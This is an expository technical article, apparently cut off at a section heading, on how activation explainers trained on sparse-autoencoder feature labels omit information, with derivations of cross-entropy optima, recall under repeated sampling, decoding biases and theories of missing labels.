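# How activation explainers inherit errors from incomplete and noisy interpretability labels

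## How activation explainers are trained and where their labels come from

An activation explainer is a language model trained to describe in words what another language model, the subject model, represents internally. The subject model converts each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers and updates that vector layer by layer. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation, and it usually carries several pieces of information. For example, in the sentence "By winter the soldiers were forced to retreat," the activation at "retreat" might encode warfare, the season, compulsion and movement back toward an earlier place. The training data might describe this activation as "verbs of return or reversal". That description is true, and an explainer can learn something from it, but it leaves out the war, the winter and the compulsion.

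The example is only partly invented. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, show a component of a real model that responds to snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". A language model labeled it "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Many explainers learn from tens of thousands of labels like this one. Nobody has a complete list of what any activation contains, so the labels can't be checked against one. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, object that training on such labels "amounts to a guess about what activations contain".

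### Features, active sets and labels

Most of these labels describe the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature. Write x for the activation, vᵢ for the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) for its strength in this activation and b for a fixed offset. Then

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Training reduces the error of this approximation, while a sparsity constraint, often a penalty on the feature strengths, pushes most strengths to zero. A small set of active features then accounts for the activation at any given token (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026). The features with non-zero strength form the active set, and k is its size.

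In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, k, the number of active features, stays below 60. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained autoencoders with 65,000 features each, of which about 80 are active on an average token. A label that names one of those 80 features therefore covers about 1.25 percent of the active set. This percentage counts every active feature equally, regardless of how strongly it is active. It also leaves out any information that no active feature expresses, which x can contain because the sum of the features only approximates it.

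A feature is a direction with no label. To label features with EleutherAI's pipeline, Paulo and colleagues first run the subject model and the autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then show a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature fires. The prompt marks the activating tokens with delimiters and lists their activation strengths, and the model writes a short description of what the snippets share. This costs about $200 per million features.

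The label depends on which snippets are chosen. Many pipelines use only the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this yields concise, specific labels that fit the strongest cases but miss the rest of the distribution, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths can yield labels too broad to be informative. Some features can't be labeled this way at all. One feature makes the subject model produce words about reputation, but no simple pattern in the input predicts when it fires. Others depend on more than 32 tokens of context. In one large dictionary, 15 percent of the features never fired on the sample, so there were no snippets from which to label them.

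Most explainers get their labels from Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts machine-written descriptions of features. Because these descriptions vary in reliability, *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) filters them before training. It uses another language model to grade how coherent the pattern in the examples is, how specific the label is and how well the examples support the label.

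### Three scores for a label

Researchers cannot compare a label with a feature's true meaning, so they test whether the label predicts the feature's behavior. If a feature is labeled "city names", for example, they test whether it fires on the names of cities.

The generation score measures how often a feature activates on text written to fit its label. For example, a language model given only the label "city names" might write "We flew from Paris to Tokyo." If the feature activates anywhere in that sentence, it counts as a success for the label.

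The detection score measures how well a judge, also a language model, can use the label to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. For example, if five of ten passages activate the feature and the judge sorts eight of the ten correctly using the label "city names", its accuracy is 80 percent.

To compute the simulator score, a model reads the label and predicts the feature's strength at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true strengths. For example, if the true strengths for the four words "She flew to Paris" are 0, 0, 0, 5 and the predictions are 0, 1, 0, 4, the score is 0.97.

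The scores can rank the same labels differently. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, point out that a broad label may match many activating passages but be a poor guide to writing one. They also note that a narrow label may reliably trigger the feature but miss some of the passages where it fires. A label can therefore get a high generation score while covering only part of a feature.

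All three scores also test a description against a single direction. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the simulator score to whole activations by treating the activation as the direction and measuring how closely other tokens align with it. But a description of the dominant theme can correlate well with that alignment and still name few of the active features. Measuring omission requires computing recall of the active set, which is the share of an activation's active features that the explainer's output describes.

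### From a vector to a training loss

A language model reads tokens, and a vector from the middle of another network is not one. Explainers get around this with a placeholder. The prompt contains a dummy token and a request to explain it, and at that position the program inserts the vector into the explainer's own computation. Karvonen and colleagues do so after the second layer, by addition. If h is what the explainer already holds at the placeholder and v is the vector to be explained, the new value is

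h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so one explainer can accept whole activations, differences between activations and single feature directions without separate calibration. It also discards the original length of v, so the explainer sees only a direction. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h outright at this layer, activations at the placeholder grew about 100,000-fold during training.

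Other designs differ in where they add the vector and which parts they train. Li and colleagues insert the vector where the embedding of a word would go. Meng and colleagues add it across a whole span of prompt tokens and train only the layers above. Pepper and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small adapter in front of it. The simplest useful adapter multiplies the vector by a learned number and adds a learned offset, a total of 4,097 trainable values for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The strength of the injection also matters. The post *Building better activation oracles* tentatively recommends twice the matched length as a default.

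Training then works as it does for any language model. For a label y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and a prompt q, the loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, v, q)

The sum includes only the label's tokens. If the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8, the loss is −log(0.5 × 0.8), about 0.92. Putting probability on another description, such as "European capitals", does not lower the loss on this example, even if the activation also carries that feature, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one and less is left for the label.

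### From patching to Activation Oracles

The earliest methods involved no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into an unmodified language model and prompt it for an explanation. According to Pepper and colleagues, the result depends on how strongly the vector is scaled, the best scale differs from vector to vector, and a small change in scale can produce fluent text with no basis in the activation. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, attribute this brittleness to a mismatch between the word embeddings that a model's first layers normally process and the mid-layer activations that these methods insert there. Trained explainers do much better. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested several methods on questions about the gist and details of short texts, giving each method only an activation from Llama-3.1-8B.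 On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained methods scored 0.03 (Patchscopes) and 0.12 (SelfIE), while the trained ones scored 0.42 (an Activation Oracle) and 0.48 (LatentQA).

LatentQA, first released in 2024, treats the problem as question answering. Pan and colleagues build each example from a control prompt, which sets a behavior, and a stimulus, which is an ordinary request. With the control "Imagine you are a pirate" and a question about the color of the sky, the subject model answers in pirate speech. OpenAI's o1-preview then writes questions and answers about the behavior, such as an answer saying that the assistant will speak like a pirate. The explainer starts as a copy of the subject model. It receives the question and the subject model's layer 15 activations, inserted at the explainer's layer 0, and is trained to predict the answer. The dataset has 16,732 examples, of which 8,703 are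 about information placed in the prompt, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas.

In some examples, Pan and colleagues withhold the activations of the control prompt. Otherwise the explainer could copy the word "pirate" from them and never learn to find the persona in the activations of the later question, where the subject model's attention has carried it. They also had to word the control prompts more strongly, because the subject model did not always follow them. An answer such as "like a pirate" records what the prompt asked for, so it may describe the activation wrongly if the subject model ignored the prompt. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the data "pseudo-labeled". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, credits the method with fixing the mismatch in Patchscopes but lists how far the learned mapping generalizes as one of the remaining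 difficulties.

Karvonen and colleagues kept the question format and expanded the training data to about a million examples. About 64,000 come from LatentQA's collection, and another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the explainer must predict the text just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. The activations come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject model, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in runs. Training changes only added low-rank weights and takes about 10 hours on one H100 processor for an 8-billion-parameter model. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, have since worked on a version that takes activations from several layers together.

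The text-prediction task takes its targets from the corpus, so it needs no written labels and the supply is practically unlimited. The preceding text is correct by construction, but the following text is a less precise target because an activation is compatible with many continuations and the corpus contains only one of them.

### Three kinds of supervision

The omissions an explainer can learn depend on which inputs and target texts are paired in its training. Three training setups differ in whether the input is one feature or a whole activation, and in where the target text comes from.

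In isolated-feature supervision, each training example pairs a single direction vᵢ with the label of feature i. The main published explainers trained on feature labels use this method. Li and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B autoencoders with 131,000 features per layer and labels from Neuronpedia. Meng and colleagues train on 12,000 to 48,000 filtered pairs per autoencoder, and Pepper and colleagues use 45,418 pairs from one layer of the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts with such pairs and then refines the explainer with feedback from the subject model. Karvonen and colleagues tried a variant, turning about 45,000 labels with detection scores above 80 percent into 180,000 yes-or-no questions, but the gains were mixed and they dropped the data from the final recipe.

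A label for an isolated direction can't omit other active features, because there are none, but it can still miss part of what its one feature responds to. Describing a whole activation after training is harder. Li and colleagues rightly treat this as a test outside the training distribution, because nothing in the training data shows how to describe a sum of 60 or 80 directions.

Source-text supervision uses whole activations and takes its targets from the passage that produced them, either as questions and answers or as the text itself. LatentQA and Activation Oracles use this approach. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does too, training an adapter on a reconstruction task and then on up to 951,000 question-answer pairs. The system of Zhao and colleagues learns to reproduce a source text of up to 64 tokens from its last activation. A question narrows the target, so an explainer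 asked about the assistant's tone omits nothing if it doesn't mention the topic. A drawback is that the passage records what the subject model read, which may differ from what the model computed or kept. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use both kinds of input, pairing activations with their preceding text and feature directions with the passages that activate them most, but their model writes example passages instead of descriptions.

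In sampled-description supervision, the explainer receives a whole activation x, and its target is the label of one feature i sampled from the active set of x. For the soldiers' retreat, the target might be "verbs of return or reversal", but a different draw would have given a label about warfare or winter. Such data would be easy to make, because large sets of labels already exist and running the model on any text produces activations.

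No published explainer known as of late 2026 trains in exactly this way, though a few come close. Pepper and colleagues compute vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics and give each one 15 to 20 machine-written descriptions, so the explainer trains on several true targets for one input. But the descriptions are synonyms and paraphrases of the topic at different levels of detail, so each conveys much of the same information. Meng and colleagues inject several feature directions together, but only to probe an explainer already trained on single ones. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) compresses activations into a sparse set of concepts and trains a decoder to predict upcoming text from them, without labels. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026),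 also learn without labels, by reconstructing the activation from its description.

Sampled-description supervision is therefore a simplified case that isolates omission. Every target can be true while each example omits k − 1 other true answers, so one can derive how cross-entropy training treats the omitted answers. Experiments are needed to test whether the result holds for real explainers. The theory applies most directly to source-text training with open-ended targets, where the target is one of many texts that would fit. It applies only by analogy to isolated-feature training, where the explainer is not given a mixture until after training.

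### Missing labels, wrong labels and the word "consistency"

A training pair can be missing a label or contain a wrong one. In the opening example, "verbs of return or reversal" is true of the activation, but the pair omits warfare without marking it as either absent or unknown. A wrong label makes a false claim about the feature. For example, a label writer who sees 40 snippets about soldiers might write "military history" for a feature that tracks retreats of any kind, including a company's retreat from a market.

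A single label can have both defects. A description drawn from a feature's strongest examples may be right for those examples but wrong for a token where the feature is only weakly active. Isolated-feature training never attaches the label to a particular token, so in that setting the label is an incomplete account of the feature. Sampled-description training would attach the label to every activation that includes the feature, and the explainer would learn a false description of those where the feature is weak. A label can therefore pass a detection test built on strong examples and still add errors when it is used to describe whole activations.

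"Consistency" also has two meanings in this literature. A training method is statistically consistent if it converges to the best possible predictor as data grows without limit. Agreement across samples is how often a trained explainer's repeated descriptions of the same activation match in meaning. Agreement was high when Pepper and colleagues drew five descriptions of a vector from a prompt about propagating gradients through a neural network, since all five named backpropagation or the automatic differentiation behind it. Neither property implies the other. An explainer that answers "English text" to every activation has perfect agreement but has learned almost nothing, while one that has learned the exact distribution of a randomly drawn label will give different answers across samples.

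## What a model learns from one description drawn at random

A well-trained explainer asked twice about the same activation may give two different answers, both true. This follows from the cross-entropy loss when each training target is the label of one feature drawn at random from the active set.

### The cross-entropy optimum

Write q(d) for the probability that the sampling procedure picks description d for this activation, and p(d) for the probability that the explainer gives to d. The token losses of a label add up to −log p(d), so the average loss over many draws is

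L(p) = −Σ q(d) log p(d)

where the sum runs over all descriptions that the sampler can pick. To see which p makes this smallest, compare any p with the choice p = q:

L(q) − L(p) = Σ q(d) log(p(d)/q(d)) ≤ Σ q(d) (p(d)/q(d) − 1) = Σ p(d) − 1 ≤ 0

The first inequality holds because log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. The last one holds because probabilities cannot sum to more than one. So an explainer that reproduces the sampling distribution exactly has a lower average loss than one that produces any other distribution.

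If the k active features have k different labels and the sampler picks each equally often, the best explainer gives each label a probability of 1/k and everything else a probability of zero. If the soldiers' retreat has only two labels, one about warfare and one about winter, an explainer that puts 0.9 on warfare and 0.1 on winter has an average loss of 1.20. Putting 0.5 on each lowers the loss to log 2, or 0.69, which is the minimum. For 80 labels the minimum is log 80, or 4.38, so an explainer whose training loss stops falling near 4.38 may already fit its data as well as possible.

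In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study the general form of this problem, in which a model sees one correct answer to each question although many exist. They describe maximum-likelihood training as cloning the demonstrator's distribution over answers. They consider this unnecessary for most question answering, since a user needs only one good answer. But the distribution matters for an explainer that is supposed to report everything in an activation, because it represents the parts of the active set that a single description leaves out.

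### One label per example or all of them

It might seem that the cure is to train on all k labels of each activation. Suppose the loss averages over the whole active set:

L_all(p) = −(1/k) Σᵢ log p(dᵢ)

The average loss over all 80 labels is exactly the expected loss when the sampler draws one label at random. Both versions have the same optimum, so an explainer trained on the average would still produce one description at a time, each with probability 1/80. The information is lost at output, when someone asks for a single description. Training on one text that lists all the labels would be a different task with a different optimum.

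Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove the corresponding theorem for classifiers. They show that training on single labels has the same minimizer and the same minimum loss as training on the exact probability of every label, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

Training on one description drawn at random makes the gradient noisier. If each description is a class with its own score, the gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities p minus the target. At the optimum, averaging over all labels gives a gradient of zero on every example. A single label drawn from k gives a gradient with an expected squared length of 1 − 1/k, or 0.9875 for 80 labels. Each update pushes the explainer toward the drawn label and away from the other 79, and only the average over many updates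 is zero. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) uses the law of total variance to explain why single-label losses vary more. The loss varies across inputs and across labels drawn for the same input, and training on full probabilities removes only the second source of variance. In the analysis by Morad and colleagues, full probabilities also remove a term that otherwise keeps training from settling exactly at the optimum.

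### A fixed choice and a fresh draw

A dataset can store one randomly chosen label per activation, or the training program can draw a new label each time the activation comes up. The two methods are identical during a single pass through the data but differ once training repeats examples.

Drawing a new label on each pass gradually exposes the explainer to more of each active set. After E passes, it has been trained on about k(1 − (1 − 1/k)^E) of the k labels, or about 9.5 after ten passes when k = 80. Each new draw is still unpredictable, so memorizing earlier draws does not help, and the average loss for k = 80 can't stay below 4.38.

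When each training activation keeps the same stored label, the explainer can push its training loss toward zero by memorizing those labels and giving each a probability close to one. Joshi and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model trained by likelihood matches the recorded labels on its training inputs. Its behavior on new inputs depends on how it generalizes, which the likelihood alone does not determine. Their simplest example has two answers, 0 and 1, and two possible rules, one under which only 0 is correct and one under which both are. If the first rule is true, every demonstration is a 0, but the second rule also fits the data perfectly, so the trained model may answer 1 on questions it has not seen.

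An explainer that has memorized fixed choices may also give most of its probability to one arbitrary label on new activations. Its samples would then match more often, so drawing more of them would reveal less of the active set. When k distinct labels are sampled equally often, a training loss well below log k is a warning sign of this problem.

Sampled-description training is a form of single-positive learning. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) defines this setting for images that have one confirmed label and no confirmed absences. One of its comparisons is between two losses for the unmarked labels. The first, like sampled-description training, makes a new random draw each time an image comes up in training, picking one unmarked label to treat as absent. The second treats all unmarked labels as absent, with a small weight. The two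 losses are equal in expectation, but Cole and colleagues warn that they may behave quite differently in practice.

Repeated draws help only if the sampler can return every label. If a pipeline always uses the label of the strongest feature, every draw for a given activation returns the same label, and the explainer that best fits those labels never mentions anything else. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) prove in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that such gaps can make learning impossible even when the learner needs to produce only one correct label. Their example has two kinds of task. In the first, label 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the input. In the second, exactly 2 and 3 are always correct. A learner that sees the full set of correct labels for one input can tell which kind of task it has, but if it sees only single labels and the demonstrator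 never shows label 1, it cannot tell however many it sees.

Hanneke and colleagues also show that, even when learning from single labels is possible, it can require many more examples. If each input has at most ℓ correct labels, the number of full sets needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number of single labels can grow as 1/ε^ℓ. With two correct labels, halving the error can then take four times as many examples instead of twice as many. This is a worst case over all demonstrators, and it is of little use for predicting how explainers with 80 labels per activation behave, because at ℓ = 80 the lower bound only starts to matter when the permitted error falls below about 0.04 percent.

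### The case of 80 active features

Karvonen and colleagues' autoencoders use k = 80. If the labels are true and all different, the sampler picks them equally often, and the explainer has reached the optimum, then every output is true but describes only one of the 80 active features, or 1.25 percent.

Drawing more outputs helps slowly because of repeats. A given label is missing from n independent samples with probability (79/80)ⁿ, so the expected recall of the active set is

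R(n) = 1 − (79/80)ⁿ

Ten samples recover about 12 percent of the labels on average. It takes 56 samples to pass 50 percent, and 80 samples reach 63 percent. An expected recall of 95 percent takes about 240 samples, and collecting every label takes about 400 on average. These figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured, and an explainer that sometimes produces false descriptions would need more samples.

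Karvonen and colleagues gave an auditing agent ten sampled outputs from an Activation Oracle and tested whether the agent could work out what a model had been fine-tuned on. Ten outputs can be plenty for that, since the agent is looking for one prominent fact and can question the model afterwards. But if an activation had 80 equally likely descriptions, ten outputs would leave out 88 percent of them.

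Much of the slowness comes from drawing independently, which allows repeats. Without repeats, an explainer would cover 12.5 percent of the 80 labels with ten outputs, only slightly more than with independent draws, but it would cover all of them with 80 outputs.

Two independent samples agree when both draw the same label, which happens with probability Σ q(d)², here 80 × (1/80)² = 1/80. Ten samples are all different 56 percent of the time. Disagreement is therefore correct for an optimal explainer. But samples from an explainer that makes up a new description each time would agree just as rarely, so telling the two apart requires checking each description against the active set.

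A description with a probability of 1.25 percent can read exactly like one with a probability of 100 percent, so readers can't judge an output's probability from its wording. Karvonen and colleagues note that their explainers are not trained to express uncertainty and often give an answer even when their confidence is low.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, give a further reason to ask for several outputs. Suppose there are two possible answers, only one is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one slightly more than half the time. A learner that may return only one answer has to estimate which is more common, and needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to match the demonstrator to within ε, while a learner that may return two can return both. Across their whole setting, allowing two or more responses reduces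 the worst-case number of examples from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. They score a set of responses by its best member, so the theorem does not cover recall. But the same problem of near-ties arises when someone asks for the single most probable description and 80 candidates have nearly equal probabilities, because tiny training errors then determine which one ranks first.

### Why generic text wins

Features often share a label. Suppose that 4 of the 80 active features are labeled "punctuation in formal text" and the other 76 each have their own label. The sampler then picks the shared label with a probability of 4/80, or 5 percent, and each of the others with a probability of 1.25 percent. Choosing the most probable output therefore gives the shared label every time.

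The explainer may have learned the other 76 descriptions just as well, but choosing the most probable one hides them. It also makes different activations look alike. If a generic label such as "punctuation in formal text" applies to several features in most activations, it will be the most probable description of nearly every activation, and agreement across samples will be perfect.

Intermediate temperatures have the same bias. Lowering the sampling temperature raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results, which favors outputs that are already likely. If this applied to complete descriptions, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the shared label from 5 percent to 17 percent. More samples would agree, even though the explainer had learned nothing new.

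Recall computed by counting active features does not penalize the shared label. That label describes four features, so its recall is 5 percent, four times that of any specific label. But a reader may learn more about what sets this activation apart from one of the specific labels.

Replacing likelihood with a different learning rule could make the problem worse. Joshi and colleagues analyze a simple rule that keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and outputs the answer that is correct under most of them. This is sensible when any correct answer will do. For explainers, the rule would favor descriptions that are true under many hypotheses about an activation, and those tend to be broad.

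### Shared opening words

Language models write one token at a time, which adds a bias unrelated to meaning. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable next token at each step, but the resulting text may not be the most probable complete text.

Suppose an explainer has five possible descriptions. "Legal contracts" is the most probable, at 30 percent. The other four are "references to winter", "references to retreat", "references to soldiers" and "references to orders", at 17.5 percent each. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it starts with "references", which has a probability of 70 percent because four descriptions begin with it. Each of the four endings then has a probability of 25 percent. Greedy decoding therefore produces a description with an overall probability of 17.5 percent and never produces "legal contracts".

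Machine-written labels use stock openings such as "references to" or "terms related to". If 20 of 80 equally likely labels begin with "references to" and no other opening is as common, greedy decoding will always choose one of those 20. The first token can determine this choice. For example, Meng and colleagues end their explainer's prompt with "The target concept is:", so the next word rules out every description that begins differently.

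*A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification* (Wydmuch et al., 2018) studies the same structure in classifiers that arrange very many labels in a tree. The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of the choices along its path, and finding the most probable labels requires a search of the tree. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs, would fix the example above. With two candidates, it keeps both "legal" and "references to" and finds that "legal contracts" has the higher total probability. Beam search removes the bias toward common openings but not the bias toward shared labels, because a shared label really is the most probable text.

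### Sampling by activation strength

Drawing all active features equally often gives a feature that barely fires the same weight as the main theme. A natural alternative is to draw each feature in proportion to its strength:

q(dᵢ) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

The derivation of the optimum holds for any sampling distribution, so if labels are drawn in proportion to feature strength, the explainer learns those probabilities. Suppose that one of 80 features has a strength of 20, nine have a strength of 5 each and seventy have a strength of 0.5 each. The strengths add up to 100, so the strongest feature's label has a probability of 20 percent, the next nine have 5 percent each and the remaining seventy have 0.5 percent each.

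Each weak feature has only a 4.9 percent chance of appearing in ten samples and takes 200 samples on average to appear. But the seventy weak features together make up 35 percent of the outputs, so about one output in three describes one of them.

| Sampling of 80 features | Most probable output | Two samples agree | Expected recall from 10 samples | Samples for 95% expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
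| Equal, all labels different | all tied at 1.25% | 1.25% | 11.8% | 239 |
| Equal, four features share a label | shared label, 5% | 1.4% | 13.2% | 235 |
| By strength, all labels different | strongest feature, 20% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 572 |

Strength-weighted sampling reduces the lowest possible training loss from 4.38 to 3.52 because it makes the target easier to guess. But recall gets worse, so losses from datasets with different sampling rules can't be used to rank explainers by how much they reveal.

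Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the explanation is for. If recall is weighted by feature strength, the single most probable output has a recall of 20 percent in this example. Someone who wants the gist of an activation would prefer that output, but an auditor looking for a faint sign of deception would not, because the only feature that matters may be a weak one.

### Recall, precision and the pick-one-label result

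Research on multi-label classification calls this kind of training pick-one-label. When an example has several correct labels, the method chooses one at random and trains the model as if it were the only one. Wydmuch and colleagues proved that the method can rank labels wrongly even with unlimited data. *Multilabel reductions* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2019) then showed that whether the ranking is wrong depends on how success is measured.

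Suppose a model ranks all labels and returns the top m. Precision is the share of those m labels that are correct. Recall is the share of all correct labels that are among the m. Let yᵢ be 1 if label i is correct for the input and 0 if it isn't. To maximize expected precision, the model should rank labels by the probability that each is correct, P(yᵢ = 1 | x). To maximize expected recall, it should rank them by

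sᵢ(x) = P(yᵢ = 1 | x) · E[ 1/(1 + Σ yⱼ) | yᵢ = 1, x ]

where the sum runs over all labels other than i. The extra factor is the average of one divided by the number of correct labels, taken over the cases where label i is correct. A label gets more credit for being correct when few others are, because it then makes up a larger share of what there is to find.

This is also the probability that pick-one-label draws label i, because the label must be correct and then be chosen from among the correct labels. Menon and colleagues prove that the optimum of pick-one-label training with cross-entropy is sᵢ(x). This optimum therefore ranks labels for recall but not, in general, for precision.

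A counterexample from Wydmuch and colleagues shows the difference. For some input, label A alone is correct with probability 0.1, A and B are both correct with probability 0.5, and C alone is correct with probability 0.4.

| Label | Probability of being correct | Probability of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.5/2 = 0.35 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5/2 = 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A model trained with pick-one-label puts C first, although A is more likely to be correct. With one output, its expected precision is 0.4, while answering A would give 0.6. Its expected recall is also 0.4, because C is the whole answer whenever it is correct. Answering A would give a recall of 0.35, because when A is correct, it is usually only half of the answer. Menon and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic data with ten labels and 10,000 training examples. Training with the averaged loss, which has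 the same expected value as pick-one-label, gave better recall. A version that gives more weight to examples with many labels gave better precision.

For explainers, the conflict mostly disappears. An autoencoder computes its feature strengths from the activation x, so x determines which features are active. Each label is then either correct or not, and the number of correct labels is a constant k. The extra factor is therefore 1/k for every active feature. Both rankings put all active features above all inactive ones, so the top m labels are all correct for any m up to k. Wydmuch and colleagues also prove that pick-one-label keeps the right order when the labels are statistically independent given the input, but explainers don't need that condition.

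The theorem concerns the order of the labels and does not guarantee that an explainer will reveal many of them. With 80 active features, even the best single output has a recall of 1.25 percent, though its precision is 100 percent.

The argument also requires that the explainer can determine the active set from its input, which may not be true. The usual method of inserting an activation discards its length, but a feature can pass its threshold in a long activation and not in a shorter one with the same direction. An explainer may also be too small to distinguish similar activations. It then gives one distribution for a mixture of active sets, and, as in the counterexample, that distribution favors labels from activations with few active features. For example, if 40 percent of the activations it can't distinguish contain only C, it will rank C first, although A is present in more of them.

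What the model learns also depends on how the label is drawn. Menon and colleagues consider drawing a single label in proportion to its probability of being correct, instead of evenly from the correct set. Training on such labels optimizes neither precision nor recall unless each example is also weighted by its expected number of correct labels. If labels are drawn in proportion to activation strength, the same reasoning as for equal draws shows that the optimal model ranks them by their expected share of the total strength, which is the right order for a strength-weighted version of recall.

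### Recovering the whole set

An optimal explainer gives every active feature's label a non-zero probability, so in principle one could recover all of these labels from it. This would involve computing the probability of each of the dictionary's 65,000 labels and keeping those above a threshold. At ten tokens per label, that means scoring 650,000 tokens for each activation. When the autoencoder is available, running it and looking up the labels takes far less compute. Scoring is more useful for an explainer that has learned to describe things the dictionary lacks, but then there is no complete list of candidates to score.

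Even with a list, the threshold is hard to set. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods that turn an ordinary classifier's output into a set of labels. It stresses that an ordinary classifier's probabilities sum to one, while the probabilities that several labels are each present can sum to much more. Every active feature is certainly present, yet its label gets a probability of only 1/k. Menon and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case in which all L labels are certainly correct but each gets a score of 1/L, which looks like low relevance.

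So the right threshold depends on k, the number of active features, which varies from token to token. When 80 features are active, each label has a probability of 1.25 percent, and a threshold of 1 percent recovers all of them. When 200 are active, each label has a probability of 0.5 percent, and the same threshold recovers none. Always taking the top 80 labels also fails, because it adds 40 false labels when 40 features are active and misses 120 when 200 are active.

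A rule from the survey by Chzhen and colleagues adapts better. It adds labels in order of probability until they add up to a chosen share of the total. With a share of 95 percent and equal sampling, it returns 76 of 80 labels or 190 of 200, which is 95 percent recall in both cases. It works less well with strength-weighted sampling. In the example with three levels of strength, the ten strongest features account for 65 percent of the probability, so reaching 95 percent also takes 60 of the 70 weak ones. Each weak feature has a probability of 0.5 percent, which is easy to confuse with a small error in the explainer.

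Paraphrases split the probability of a feature among several texts. If each of the 80 features has five equally common wordings, there are 400 possible outputs at 0.25 percent each. Two samples still agree in meaning 1 time in 80, but they match word for word only 1 time in 400. Expected recall from repeated sampling does not change, but no text now reaches a 1 percent threshold, and the 80 most probable texts may come from as few as 16 features. If one feature always has the same wording, its label keeps its full 1.25 percent and is more probable than any paraphrased label. Grouping outputs by meaning before applying a threshold or picking the most probable one would remove this effect, but not the advantage of a label that several features share.

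Label smoothing is a common training technique that mixes a little uniform probability into every target. In Cole and colleagues' version, the new target is 1 − ε times the original plus ε times a uniform distribution over the labels. With ε = 0.1 and 65,000 labels, each of the 80 active labels gets about 1.125 percent and each inactive one about 0.00015 percent. Active labels still rank above inactive ones, so a threshold between the two values recovers the whole set. But one in ten samples now describes an inactive feature, so the expected recall from ten samples drops from 11.8 to 10.7 percent.

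Language models usually apply smoothing to each token instead, so errors accumulate over the length of the description. If an explainer learned the smoothed targets exactly, each token would have a 10 percent chance of being drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and about 57 percent of eight-token descriptions (1 − 0.9⁸) would contain at least one such token.

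## Theories of missing labels and the corrections they offer

Few datasets with many possible labels are complete, because checking every label on every example takes too long. Machine learning researchers have proposed many corrections, mostly for photographs. Each correction relies on an assumption about how the labels went missing and can make a model worse if that assumption is wrong for the data.

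### Three kinds of incomplete data

*Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (2020) defines partial-label learning as learning from examples that each have several candidate labels, exactly one of which is true. For example, a news photo might show one person while its caption names three, and the dataset does not mark which name is right.

In single-positive learning, an example can have several true labels, but the dataset includes only one. For instance, a photo of a person cycling past a dog is labeled only "bicycle".

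In positive-unlabeled learning, a dataset has some confirmed yeses to a yes-or-no question and no confirmed noes. For example, hospital records might list the patients diagnosed with diabetes, while the other patients include both people without diabetes and people with undiagnosed diabetes. *Single-positive Multi-label Learning with Label Cardinality* (Gharib, Murena and Klami, 2025) describes single-positive learning as a special case of this problem. Each label corresponds to a separate question, such as "Is there a dog?", and every photo without the label "dog" is unlabeled for that question.

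The term "partial-label" is confusing because some research uses it for candidate sets with one true label, while other research uses it for incomplete lists of true labels, as Chen, Zhao and Li (2023) note in *Semantic Contrastive Bootstrapping for Single-positive Multi-label Recognition*.

The active features of an activation are like the cycling photo, in that several labels can be true at once. If features for warfare, winter and compulsion are all active, a training example that shows only one of those labels omits the other two. Rival explanations of a single feature are more like the caption. If one label writer proposes "military history" and another "retreats of any kind", at most one of them has correctly described what the feature tracks.

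### Choosing between rival explanations

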